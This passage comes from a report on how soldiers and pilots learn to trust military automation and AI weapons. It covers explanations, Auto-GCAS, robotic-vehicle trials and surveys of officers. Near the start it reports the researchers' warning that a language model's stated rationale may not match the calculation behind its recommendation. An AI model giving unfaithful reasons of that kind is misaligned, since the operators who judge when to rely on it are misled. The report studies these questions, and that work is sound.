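Some explanations are faithful by design. If software adds up points for speed, altitude and heading, a display of the points shows exactly how it chose the label. For a complex model, engineers often use a second program that approximates the model's behaviour by changing the inputs and recording how the output responds. A language model's rationale has no built-in connection to the calculation behind its recommendation, and Wright reports the researchers' warning that the two may not match.

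Engineers can test the reason an AI gives for a label. If the stated reason for labeling an aircraft hostile is its speed, they can enter the same track at a lower speed. If the label doesn't change, it wasn't determined by speed. But each test covers one reason in one case, and nobody on watch has time to run it.

An unfaithful rationale could slow learning as well as mislead. Suppose the software depends on the strength of the radar echo, but its rationales cite altitude. The officer would learn to distrust the software when altitude data are poor, and would miss the conditions in which it actually fails. More experience with these rationales would strengthen the officer's mistaken belief.

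An AI can report how confident it is without giving reasons, which avoids the problem of false reasons. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people made more accurate decisions when they saw the AI's confidence. But the fact-checkers in Agarwal's study overruled GPT-4o too often even when its confidence was justified. An enemy's new tactics could also make the confidence figure wrong when a commander needs it.

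### Knowing why a system fails

The idea of telling people why a machine makes mistakes predates explainable AI. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students pictures of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. With that explanation, they trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

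The result suggests that being candid about a weapon's faults may not make its users careful. A general explanation of why it makes errors, such as "the software sometimes confuses shapes", can make them seem normal and forgivable without helping anyone recognise the next one. An officer who is told that "the software confuses airliners with attackers within 20 miles of the coast" also knows when to check.

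Later work suggests that the more specific kind can help. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) report this benefit in the title of their paper, *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. In a hiring study that Romeo and Conti review, people who knew the AI might err checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and thorough checking was associated with more accurate decisions.

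Someone has to find a weakness before anyone can give a specific warning about it. Patriot's testers had found the system's weakness before 2003, but the developers of a newly updated neural network may not yet know what to warn about.

### Seconds to decide

Checking an explanation takes time. An officer who reads 240 words a minute needs 15 seconds to read a 60-word rationale. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute at most. If forty aircraft appear together, reading a rationale for each would take ten minutes.

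People often skip explanations even without such pressure. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that many participants in an online study spent little time on them. *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* reports that explanations convey a system's reasoning but make the task more complex. In another experiment that Romeo and Conti cite, 40 people gave more weight to an AI's suggestions when they had less time to decide after seeing them.

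An explanation can still be useful if it makes checking an answer easier than doing the task unaided. For example, a route drawn through a hard maze is quicker to check than to work out. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested 731 people on mazes and found that explanations could reduce over-reliance under those conditions, a result Romeo and Conti contrast with less favourable studies. An arrow showing that an aircraft is climbing is similarly quick to check. Vincennes had no such arrow, and one would probably have helped her crew more than a paragraph about why the aircraft was civilian.

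Longer explanations fit better into training and debriefing, when crews have time to dispute them. The experts in *Knowing (Not) to Know* likewise received their explanations before they started work. Crews would still need practice, because an officer who learned about the coastal problem in a classroom must remember it when a missile may be on the way. There is little evidence from military tasks, and it is not encouraging. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which 160 undergraduates managed simulated uncrewed vehicles with a system designed to be transparent. Feedback on how well their trust matched the system's performance did not help them recognise its wrong recommendations.

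### Restoring trust after a failure

An explanation after a failure might reduce the number of successes a system needs to regain its users' trust. In the earlier illustration, the officer's trust reaches 0.8 after 15 successes. One failure lowers it to 0.74, and eight more successes restore it to 0.8. If an explanation persuaded the officer to give the failure half its usual weight, four successes would be enough. The reduction would matter most to a crew that learned only from live engagements.

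It is uncertain whether explanations help people trust AI correctly and sooner. Studies of apologies and explanations after a robot's mistake have produced inconsistent results, according to an article on soldiers and robots from the Buccino Leadership Institute at Seton Hall University. The article describes Pak and Rovira's proposal that these messages work like persuasion, so their effect depends on the listener's workload, attention and motivation as well as on their content. If so, a message that works in a debriefing might fail during a fight.

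Participants in Ahn's study saw how the AI's advice turned out, but nothing was done to repair their trust after a failure. If they had followed the AI and its advice turned out worse than their own first guess, they relied on it much less in later cases and often moved their answers away from its predictions. A good explanation would tell them whether that failure was relevant to the next case.

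Users are justified in giving a failure less weight if engineers have removed its cause, or if the cause arises only in conditions that users can recognise. Users can't learn either of these things from an apology, so it may make a crew willing to switch the system back on without making them any better at judging when to do so. The Patriot case also suggests that knowing the cause may not be enough to reassure people outside the crew, since the Air Force kept its restrictions long after the inquiries.

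### Willingness, calibration and evidence

Explanations most clearly affect how willing people are to rely on a system. Written reasons increased compliance in the health competition, and an explanation brought Dzindolet's students back to an aid they would otherwise have distrusted. Ahn's charts show that the effect isn't universal, but where it occurs, it can shorten the trust lag whether or not the system deserves more trust.

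Learning when to rely on a system is harder to speed up. The most promising way is to tell users specifically where the system is weak, because this can replace experience they would otherwise need with it. These descriptions work best when users can see at a glance whether a weakness applies. The evidence for giving a general rationale with each answer is much weaker.

Explanations do not reduce the number of flawless trials needed to rule out a given failure rate for a weapon, but a faithful explanation of a single successful trial can reveal a serious fault. If it showed that the software had correctly labelled an airliner only because the aircraft was flying on a Tuesday, testers would have good reason to stop counting successes and send the software back.

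## Field studies of pilots and soldiers learning to use automation

Pilots and soldiers may work with a system for years and can die if it fails, whereas the fact-checkers and doctors in the laboratory experiments used AI for about an hour and could not be hurt by bad advice. Supporters of staged deployment hope that pilots and soldiers will learn faster if a force introduces the system step by step, but few researchers have followed users through those steps. The best-documented case is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), a safety device on the F-16 fighter that takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

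### How the system decides to take control

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out under high g-forces. Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, explain how Auto-GCAS prevents this. It locates the aircraft on a stored terrain map, projects the aircraft's path and compares that path with the ground nearby. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe.

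It acts at most about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when this manoeuvre would still clear the ground. At 500 knots, an F-16 covers about 390 metres in that time. The developers found the figure in 1997 by having pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. They would accept an automatic recovery only if it was hard and late, like their own. The 1.5 seconds also had to allow for any error in the map, the sensors or the predicted path.

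The designers of Auto-GCAS required it first to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then not to impede the mission, and only then to avoid a collision with the ground. They ranked avoiding collisions last because pilots can switch the system off, and had tended to switch off earlier warning systems that gave too many false alarms. Even with that ranking, the designers expected Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98 percent of the crashes of this kind in the historical record.

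A better warning could not have solved the problem. An alert pilot needs at least two seconds after a warning to begin a proper recovery reliably, but pilots regard a warning as a nuisance if it comes more than 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment. Any warning early enough to be useful is therefore also a nuisance. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time, so it can start later. In this case, pilots would accept the machine only once it had more authority, even though people often assume that keeping a human in the loop makes automation easier to trust.

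### What held the system back for thirty years

The Air Force began work on Auto-GCAS in 1984 and fielded it in September 2014. The table follows the history by Niedober and colleagues. Its last column is a rough judgement, because the causes overlapped.

| Period | What happened | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1992 | A research F-16 flew a limited version that measured height by radar, then versions with a terrain map | Engineering |
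| 1992–1996 | The team kept the system going only as support for other tests, until Air Force money ran out | Low priority |
| 1997–2001 | Sweden joined the work; pilots tested the 1.5-second rule; a version for all flight conditions flew in 1998, with demonstrations in 2000 and 2001 | Engineering, much of it to satisfy pilots |
| 2002–2007 | The Secretary of Defense ordered a 50 percent cut in accidents in 2003; a study made the financial case; a safety council put in $2.5 million | Low priority |
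| 2008–2010 | The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) led a full test programme | Testing |
| 2011–2014 | Engineers fitted the system to production F-16s | Engineering |

Part of the early delay was purely technical. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that the 1980s system worked, but data storage was not yet good enough to put it on operational aircraft.

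Distrust was also an obstacle. According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of air safety slides, pilots put up "fierce resistance" to Auto-GCAS despite its potential to save lives. Some decision-makers believed that good pilots don't crash, and researchers heard the saying that such accidents weed out the weak. Supporters therefore had to market the system as an improvement in combat power as well as in safety. Nobody has measured how long distrust delayed it. If distrust explains the whole gap between the demonstrations in 2001 and the new funding in 2006, it accounts for about five of the 30 years. Hardly anyone outside the test community had flown with the system by then, so experience with it could not have won over the doubters.

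The length of the trust lag depends on which date counts as the system being technically ready. The system reached the squadrons 16 years after the first version for all flight conditions and four years after testing ended in 2010. Engineers needed most of those four years to fit it to the aircraft. Neither figure measures how long pilots took to learn about the system.

The F-35 got its version of the anti-collision software much faster. Asia Times dates its first test flights to 2018, and Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019) reports that the Air Force began installing it in July 2019, seven years ahead of schedule. A year later, 92 percent of the Air Force's F-35As had software capable of running it, but it had not yet saved an F-35A. According to NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, similar systems on the F-16 and F-22 had saved eight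 pilots by 2019. The Air Force evidently accepted evidence from other aircraft in place of saves on the F-35. It is unclear how much this shortened the schedule, because Lockheed Martin credits faster development, testing and contracting.

### Test pilots and engineers

For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had helped develop Auto-GCAS and had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. Eleven of them marked their initial and current trust in the system on a graph, against how capable they thought it was. Most started out trusting it too little and ended up slightly below the line where trust matches capability.

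The pilots rated both their own trust and the system's capability, so the match between the two ratings doesn't establish that experience taught them to trust the system the right amount. A pilot who overestimated its capability and trusted it accordingly would also have given matching ratings. The pilots also gave their starting ratings from memory, and the researchers acknowledge that helping to develop the system may have biased them in its favor.

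Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, used the same interviews to find out why these pilots had come to trust the system. The main reason was the lack of false alarms. The pilots also mentioned the system's reliability in tests, a recovery that resembled their own training, and a display that let them anticipate the recovery. The display shows two arrowheads that move in from the sides of the pilot's view and meet when the recovery starts.

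Test pilots told Koltai's team that their good opinion of the engineers and managers had raised their trust before any flying, and that they would more readily trust a new technology if another pilot presented it. Reputation could also damage trust. The researchers came across gossip that Auto-GCAS had failed in a crash, although the aircraft that crashed did not have it. Some pilots thought they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system with a similar name.

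Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, who do not fly, and found almost the same pattern, with trust rising from too low to slightly below the line. The engineers attributed this to test data. People can evidently come to trust a system, and believe their trust is well calibrated, without operating it. But these engineers had worked with the data for one to 20 years, and an error would have killed someone else.

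### Pilots who had never seen it act

Operational pilots had no such history with the system. Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, analysed a survey of 142 F-16 pilots taken shortly after the first squadrons received it. The model holds that people use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use, and the survey gave this some support. Only about 12 percent of the pilots, roughly 17, had experienced an activation, so any opinions the other 125 or so had about the system's recoveries were not based on seeing one in their own cockpit.

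AFRL researchers also began a four-year study of operational pilots, visiting bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's interviews. Pilots generally received Auto-GCAS well and, in the researchers' judgement, trusted it appropriately. They stayed sceptical but were impressed by the lives it had saved. They blamed faults on hardware, which would have protected the software's reputation whether or not they were right.

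If squadrons accepted the system within about a year of getting it, their part of the delay was short compared with the 30 years of development. Four kinds of experience could have contributed to their acceptance, but no study varied one while holding the others constant.

Pilots can learn quickly from their own flying whether the system gets in the way. Someone who flies 150 times without a needless recovery can rule out a rate above about one in 50 flights. Needless recoveries were the pilots' greatest worry, so uneventful flights probably did much to reassure them. One of the engineers made a similar distinction on the graph, marking pilots' trust that the system would save them and their trust that it would not interfere as separate points.

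Pilots can learn almost nothing from personal experience about whether Auto-GCAS will work when they need it. AFRL counted ten aircraft and 11 pilots saved by July 2020, nearly six years after fielding. Air Combat Command said more than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016. At that rate, a squadron of 24 aircraft would see one save about every 15 years. Nearly every pilot who knows that Auto-GCAS works has therefore learned it from other people or from reports, such as those published about five months after fielding on the first save, over Syria.

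Those stories are a biased sample. A save leaves a grateful pilot and a recording, while a failure may leave wreckage and an argument over whether the system was on. (The tally has since grown, to 12 F-16s and three F-22s according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*.)

Test pilots gained experience much faster than fleet pilots. In the test programme that ended in 2010, they flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries, about 16 a flight, and no failures. The fleet would need almost 1,000 years to record that many saves in real emergencies. The test results rule out a failure rate above about one in 560 under the conditions the testers flew, but those conditions didn't include everything that can happen to a disoriented pilot at night.

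Testing therefore gave a few people a great deal of experience with the system before it reached everyone else, as staged deployment is meant to do, and the others could learn from that experience through briefings. Two pilots told Air Force Reserve Command that their squadron briefs its members on what the system does. One of them called the system valuable after seeing it work in person, so a demonstration may still have added something to the briefing.

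Shared experience seems to have largely replaced personal experience of a recovery in making pilots willing to leave Auto-GCAS on. The evidence is weaker on whether it also teaches them how far to trust the system. Pilots need to know that Auto-GCAS will not always save them, but few will ever experience a failure. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having it would change how they flew, and one said he was more comfortable flying lower. In an AFRL account, Hamilton, a specialist at the lab, warned pilots not to use it "as a crutch".

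The arrowheads that helped test pilots trust the system might worsen over-trust, because pilots could use them to judge how close to the ground they can fly. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Ho and colleagues later found that the arrowheads could change how operational pilots flew. Koltai and colleagues suggest testing this directly by having some pilots fly a simulator with the arrowheads and others without, then comparing their altitudes. The altitudes would be better evidence of over-trust than interviews, since a pilot may not notice flying 100 feet lower than before.

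### The live-fire trial at Fort Carson

Soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, had to learn a much less finished system. In 2020 the Army gave a platoon there armed robotic vehicles, which soldiers controlled from inside a modified armoured vehicle. The crews trained in simulation, moved on to the real vehicles in the field, and then fired live ammunition at targets (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*).

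Each robotic vehicle had an operator and a gunner. Four such crews fought seven scored engagements each, and needed 70 points out of 100 to qualify in each one. Three crews qualified in 20 of their 21 engagements combined. The fourth, the least experienced, qualified in only three of its seven because it was slow to find and hit targets. Yet the robotic-vehicle crews rated the equipment poorly.

| Average rating | Operators | Gunners |
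|---|---|---|
| The robotic vehicle is trustworthy (1 to 7) | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| The vehicle's autonomous capability (1 to 7) | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| Trust in cameras and related systems (0 to 100) | 25.9 | 50.6 |

The soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to take up the new technology, even after substantial training. At first sight, this looks like an example of the trust lag, because the crews could fight with the vehicles but would not rely on them.

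The scores, however, measure how well soldiers and machine shot together, and the soldiers had taken over much of the machine's work, so they do not show that the autonomy worked. The displays had technical faults, and the vehicles had a safety speed limit in autonomous mode, so a crew that drove by hand may have judged the equipment correctly. The vehicles were also early in development, so the crews' caution does not count as trust lag.

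The trial shows that a sequence of simulation, field training and live fire will not produce trust by itself. Auto-GCAS also went through stages, but it had years of test flights before any squadron pilot used it. The Fort Carson soldiers encountered the vehicle's faults themselves. This could be an advantage if they learned where the system was weak, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study learned more from a visibly fallible AI. It could also give the vehicle a bad reputation that lasts after the faults are fixed.

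Distrust may have spread within the crews. Gunners gave the vehicle's self-driving a low rating even though they did not drive, and Brewer and colleagues suspect the operators influenced them. A force that relies on second-hand experience to build trust in a good system should expect complaints about a bad one to spread the same way.

The averages are rough because there were only four crews and their answers varied widely. The researchers did not publish ratings from successive stages, so readers cannot tell whether trust was rising. They also tried a less direct measure, counting the words that crews used in four recorded runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up 6 to 8 percent of the talk in most runs but about 4 percent in the run with the lowest score. Word counts might eventually help to spot a struggling crew without interrupting it with a questionnaire, but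 they are closer to a measure of teamwork than of trust.

### The Army's attempt to measure trust at each stage

The Army's later work came closer to properly testing staged deployment. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data collected from 114 soldiers at six events, as part of a Pentagon effort begun in 2023 to measure calibrated trust. The events ranged from a tabletop wargame and a virtual battlefield to exercises with simulated munitions and live fire. The weapons included armed drones and four-legged robots carrying guns.

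During one three-week exercise, 11 members of a platoon learned to use an armed drone. They filled in a trust questionnaire before and after training, after missions as a platoon, and after larger missions as a company. Repeated questionnaires like these could show how much of the change in trust came from instruction and how much from use in the field. If researchers repeated the study with a more accurate drone, they could see whether trust changed sooner.

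The researchers have not yet finished their analysis, and the first problem is that this version of their questionnaire may not measure trust clearly, as they concluded themselves. They wrote it with help from experienced soldiers at West Point because earlier questionnaires mostly came from studies of civilians or of young troops with little field experience. Some questions asked whether the soldier would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire. When the team checked which answers went together, they found separate groups about carrying out the mission, about danger, and about how the machine compared with a soldier. A fourth group made little sense because favourable questions about trust counted in the wrong direction. Some questions were also confusing or asked two things at once.

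Equipment failures also cut the live firing short. Researchers assigned 18 soldiers to three groups that were meant to see a drone succeed to different degrees. This design is close to the experiment needed to test whether better performance speeds up trust, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users were able to adjust the sights and complete a round of practice. The researchers call the drones' breakdown an important fact about soldiers' trust in the weapon. Because of it, the soldiers learned how reliable the drones were that day but had much less chance to learn when to rely on a working one.

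The programme's simulation used the same terrain as the live exercises and included errors that operators and machines had really made, so soldiers could practise on failures that other soldiers had run into. Pilots had learned about Auto-GCAS mostly from its successes, but this kind of practice teaches soldiers how a system fails, which is more useful for calibrating their trust. The Army has not published the results, so it is not yet known whether the practice helped.

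### AI-flown fighters and uncrewed combat aircraft

In April 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that AI had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 the previous September. The AI had started in simulators, and on the real aircraft it flew defensive manoeuvres before attacking ones. Safety pilots were aboard but did not have to take over during the dogfights. The first AI flights were in December 2022, so the flying stages took about nine months.

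That was enough time to give the AI more authority, but it did not show that ordinary pilots had learned when to rely on it. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Such rapid change is a strength of the method, but it meant that the system a pilot experienced on the first flight was rather different from the one in the dogfight.

In a DARPA effort to measure trust, researchers at the University of Iowa fitted a training jet with sensors that recorded a pilot's physical reactions as clues to whether the pilot trusted the AI. Neither signs of calm nor a high score on a trust questionnaire can show that the pilot should rely on the AI.

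The next step is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force has an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, to work out how crews should use it before it reaches ordinary squadrons. According to the Air Force Safety Center, the programme began testing weapons integration in February 2026. The sequence is sensible, but it tracks the aircraft's progress more than that of its users.

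Researchers have learned about pilots' trust in such aircraft mainly from interviews and simulation. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* is based on interviews with 14 Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents to a developing machine. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might go on trusting it after it did something unethical. Once they thought it had matured, they would be less forgiving and would want to understand how it had reached its decision, but they doubted that they could.

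If pilots behave as they predicted, failures while a system is still being developed may do less lasting harm to their trust, so an early stage has a benefit beyond practice. A force that calls an immature system ready loses this benefit. But patience with a developing system could also keep pilots from restricting it when they should, especially if it carries live weapons.

A pilot in charge of several aircraft also has to decide whether a fault in one is a reason to doubt the others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which Lyons and colleagues used different types of drone, partly to see whether this would help pilots keep trusting the reliable ones. They found no evidence that it affected trust. The sample was small, and Lyons thought the scenario might not have given pilots enough reason to tell the types apart. If the aircraft share software,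 pilots may be right to doubt all of them after one failure.

### From saving a pilot to firing a weapon

Auto-GCAS had advantages that an AI weapon would lack. It protects the pilot who decides whether to leave it on, and who would otherwise probably die. If it fails to act, the pilot is usually no worse off than without it. A weapon that fires wrongly kills someone who had no say in how much its crew trusted it, and the commander who approved its use is accountable for the death.

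Avoiding the ground is also easier than fighting an enemy who adapts, because the ground stays where the map shows it. Testers could trigger 1,670 realistic recoveries because diving at a hillside on purpose closely resembles doing it by accident. A test range can reproduce the mechanics of firing a missile just as well, but not an enemy's attempts to deceive the system that chooses the target.

The 1.5-second rule has no obvious equivalent for most weapons. It works because any competent pilot would already have pulled up by a certain moment, so the machine can wait until then without taking a decision away from the pilot. Automatic defence against a fast missile is the closest equivalent. Choosing targets on a crowded battlefield has no such moment, because competent officers would often hold their fire.

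Second-hand experience may also lower trust. People retell saves because everyone can see what would have happened otherwise. There is little to tell when a weapon correctly holds its fire on an airliner, but news of a weapon shooting one down spreads around the world. After 2003, the stories that reached pilots about Patriot were of mistaken shootdowns. Better software would make such accidents rarer, but commanders might still hear of one failure and never learn of the thousands of times the weapon was right to hold its fire. An army could correct for this by recording those occasions and circulating them with the failures, provided it later finds out what the aircraft were.

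The method of finding out what users will tolerate is easier to apply to AI weapons. The developers of Auto-GCAS measured the limits of pilots' comfort 17 years before the system was fielded, and built it to stay within them. Developers of an air defence weapon could put crews through simulated attacks and record when they would want the software to act, hold back or prompt them. Crews might then accept the weapon sooner, but their preferences might not be safe. Pilots know from long training when to pull up, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had been trained to accept labels that were sometimes wrong.

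## What officers say about trusting AI

The developers of Auto-GCAS learned what pilots would accept by having them fly towards hillsides. When a weapon does not exist yet, researchers can only describe it to officers and ask whether they would trust it. The answers can help show which features make officers willing to rely on a weapon they have never operated, and whether more experienced officers answer differently, but they are a poor guide to what an officer would do in combat.

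### Rating imaginary weapons

The most detailed experiments come from Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 survey of officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the US military will draw its future generals and admirals from this group. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer rated nine systems, for a total of more than 800 ratings.

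The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Software then picked nine features of that technology at random. An officer might first read about a very precise ground system that collects intelligence under shared human control, and then about a less precise drone that carries out strikes by itself. Officers rated each on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

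Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Because the features vary independently, systems with maximum precision are on average like those with moderate precision in every other way, so any difference in their average ratings measures the effect of precision alone.

| Change in the imagined system | Change in trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| The highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
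| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Ground, air or space platform | No clear effect |
| Which other countries also use it | No clear effect |

The ninth feature was the number of friendly soldiers saved. Trust averaged 0.58 when the system saved the fewest.

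One step on the five-point scale equals 0.25, so most of these effects are smaller than half a step. The officers' average rating was about 0.65, on the trusting side of neutral, although Lushenko presents them as sceptical. Among the averages he quotes, only the one for systems that killed the most civilians was below neutral, at 0.47.

He also stresses international regulation, but systems under international regulation scored 0.67 and those under US regulation 0.66, a difference too small to mean anything. The officers seem to have wanted some outside oversight but not to have cared much who provided it.

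### Better performance and less control

Officers were more willing to trust a system they had never used when a line of text said it was more precise, just as a sentence about testing raised trust among the West Point cadets. But full autonomy lowered trust almost as much as maximum precision raised it. The drop was 0.12 when the system carried out strikes. If a force responds to better AI by taking the human out of the loop, its officers may trust the new weapon no more than the old one.

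Civilian deaths mattered nearly three times as much to the officers as precision. The officers were given the system's death toll, whereas a real commander would have to learn it from tests and combat, often late. The experiment can't show how long that would take. None of the nine features covered how thoroughly the system had been tested or how long other units had used it, so the results do not directly test the premise that people learn when to rely on a weapon by operating it.

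Officers' stated standards may also be too low for some uses. One wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. A tester could establish that level of accuracy with 59 flawless trials. But a weapon that wrongly labelled one friendly aircraft in 20 would mislabel 50 of every 1,000 that flew past. An officer who relied on it in a crowded sky because it met the standard would be trusting it far too much.

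Lushenko says the study is about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the scenario concerns a technology an army uses in battle, so the results are probably better evidence about weapons than about software that advises on war aims. Lushenko argues that officers use similar criteria at every level.

### Approving a system without trusting it

Another of his experiments, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), varied the level of decision directly. Officers at the same two colleges each read one of five descriptions. In four, the AI made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth, a baseline, specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. Officers then separately rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

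The officers trusted strategic AI under machine oversight least, at 18.8 percent below the baseline. With human oversight the drop was 10.5 percent, and only the larger drop held up in both of Lushenko's statistical comparisons. Human oversight seems to have restored some of the lost trust, but not all. This fits Pfaff's point that a commander can rarely tell whether a plan was good, even afterwards. Trust may take longest to build in software that advises on strategy, because officers start out most doubtful of it and learn least from using it.

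Officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight more than any other kind, about 6.5 percent above the baseline. They also supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they expected it to shorten the time between finding a target and firing on it.

An officer can distrust AI and still support its use. One in the conjoint study wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", then added that AI was a big part of the future. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss where such support comes from. Lushenko says senior officers have absorbed their leaders' message that AI will bring major change. Some may want the military to buy a system so that someone can find out whether it works. An average gap between trust and support ratings doesn't show how many individual officers approved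 of a system they distrusted.

If the gap between approval and trust is real, it weakens one version of the argument for delay. A military can buy a weapon and send it to units once enough people approve, even if few of them trust it. Crews would then start gaining experience sooner than if the military waited for trust.

Distrust can still limit how crews use AI after the military buys it. A captain might support the Navy's purchase of new targeting software but delay installing it on the ship they are responsible for, much as one captain delayed an update during the fighting with the Houthis. Procurement figures would then show rapid adoption while crews left the software in manual mode or rechecked every label. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) similarly treats acquiring military AI and building servicemembers' trust in it as separate problems.

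A service can also override its officers' doubts. The US Army changed its guidance to make automatic mode the default for Patriot. An officer under orders may rely on a system without trusting it, and would not learn from those orders when the system was likely to fail.

### Australian cadets and fully autonomous weapons

Junior officers will lead many of the units that work beside armed robots. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. They asked how willing each trainee would be to deploy in a team with potentially lethal robots at four levels of independence.

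Only 3.3 percent were unwilling when a human controlled all of the robot's functions, and 6 percent when the robot could also perform some preprogrammed ones. Willingness fell to 51.7 percent for a robot that could decide how to use force within a predefined area without direct human oversight. The last robot could set its own tasks in any environment and learn from its mistakes, with no human input.

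The share of trainees unwilling to deploy with that last robot was 41.9 percent in the Navy, 48.2 percent in the Army and 50 percent in the Air Force, or about 47 percent overall when weighted by group size. Galliott and Wyatt write that a "significant majority" would not deploy with it, but the figure passes half only if trainees who were unsure are included.

The wording probably affected the answers. Twenty-seven trainees were unwilling to deploy even with a robot under complete human control, a description that fits equipment the Australian forces already use. The descriptions also left out how well each robot performed, so the trainees were reacting to its independence and to their own guesses about its reliability.

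Officers' answers to a separate question suggest that better performance would address some of their worries. About 86 percent rated targeting accuracy as an important risk, and 83 percent said the same of safety. But 75.5 percent also rated the loss of human control as an important risk, and greater accuracy would not restore that control.

Galliott and Wyatt think a commander's reluctance would spread through a 30-person platoon, and that soldiers would then ignore the robot or leave it behind. The survey did not test this, but it is plausible given the Fort Carson trial, where gunners rated self-driving poorly without having operated it.

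### Whether experience predicts trust

If operating experience matters as much as the argument for delay assumes, people with more of it should judge AI differently. Seniority is the easiest measure of that experience to obtain. In November 2023 Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to nearly 500 American cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students as officers. Lushenko reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the war college officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

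Officers who had served longer were therefore more cautious, perhaps because they had learned how badly new equipment can fail. If so, experience reduced their trust rather than slowly raising it from a low starting point. Lushenko also cites research in which people's high initial trust in AI fell as they saw it make errors.

Other differences could explain the result equally well. The officers were older and had grown up without smartphones, and some had been responsible for other people's lives in combat. Most of their experience was with people and conventional weapons. The two surveys covered different generations at almost the same time, so they can't show whether the cadets will become more cautious as they rise through the ranks.

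In the experiment with five descriptions, Lushenko found that officers with more education trusted AI less, the same pattern as with seniority. He takes this to mean that greater or more specialised knowledge raises doubts about the technology. However, the result is a correlation, and officers with higher degrees in history or strategy may not know more about AI. The West Point study used a more direct measure, AI background, which did not predict who followed wrong advice.

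Hands-on use matters most to the argument but has the least evidence. The officer and cadet surveys did not compare people who had operated a particular AI weapon with those who had only read about one. An older dispute over drones offers a hint. In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that the personnel who direct air strikes for ground troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones when those troops were under fire. Lushenko notes that drone operators in particular contested the findings. The operators may have known better what their aircraft could do, but they also had a reputation to defend.

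Training might build some of the trust that otherwise comes from experience. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), a study by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, questions the assumption that young personnel will trust AI automatically. On the podcast, Lushenko said their research showed that cadets could be trained to trust and support battlefield AI under machine control about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. If that is right, an academy could make future officers willing to rely on such weapons before the weapons arrive.

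But Sparrow warned in the same conversation that people who grow up with a technology may not be critical enough of it, and that being used to something is different from understanding it. Training that raised cadets' trust in every system equally would not help them tell reliable systems from unreliable ones.

West Point cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than comparable members of the public, according to Defense One (2026). A single trust rating can't distinguish an officer with both feelings from one who has no strong opinion.

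### How the answers change with time and place

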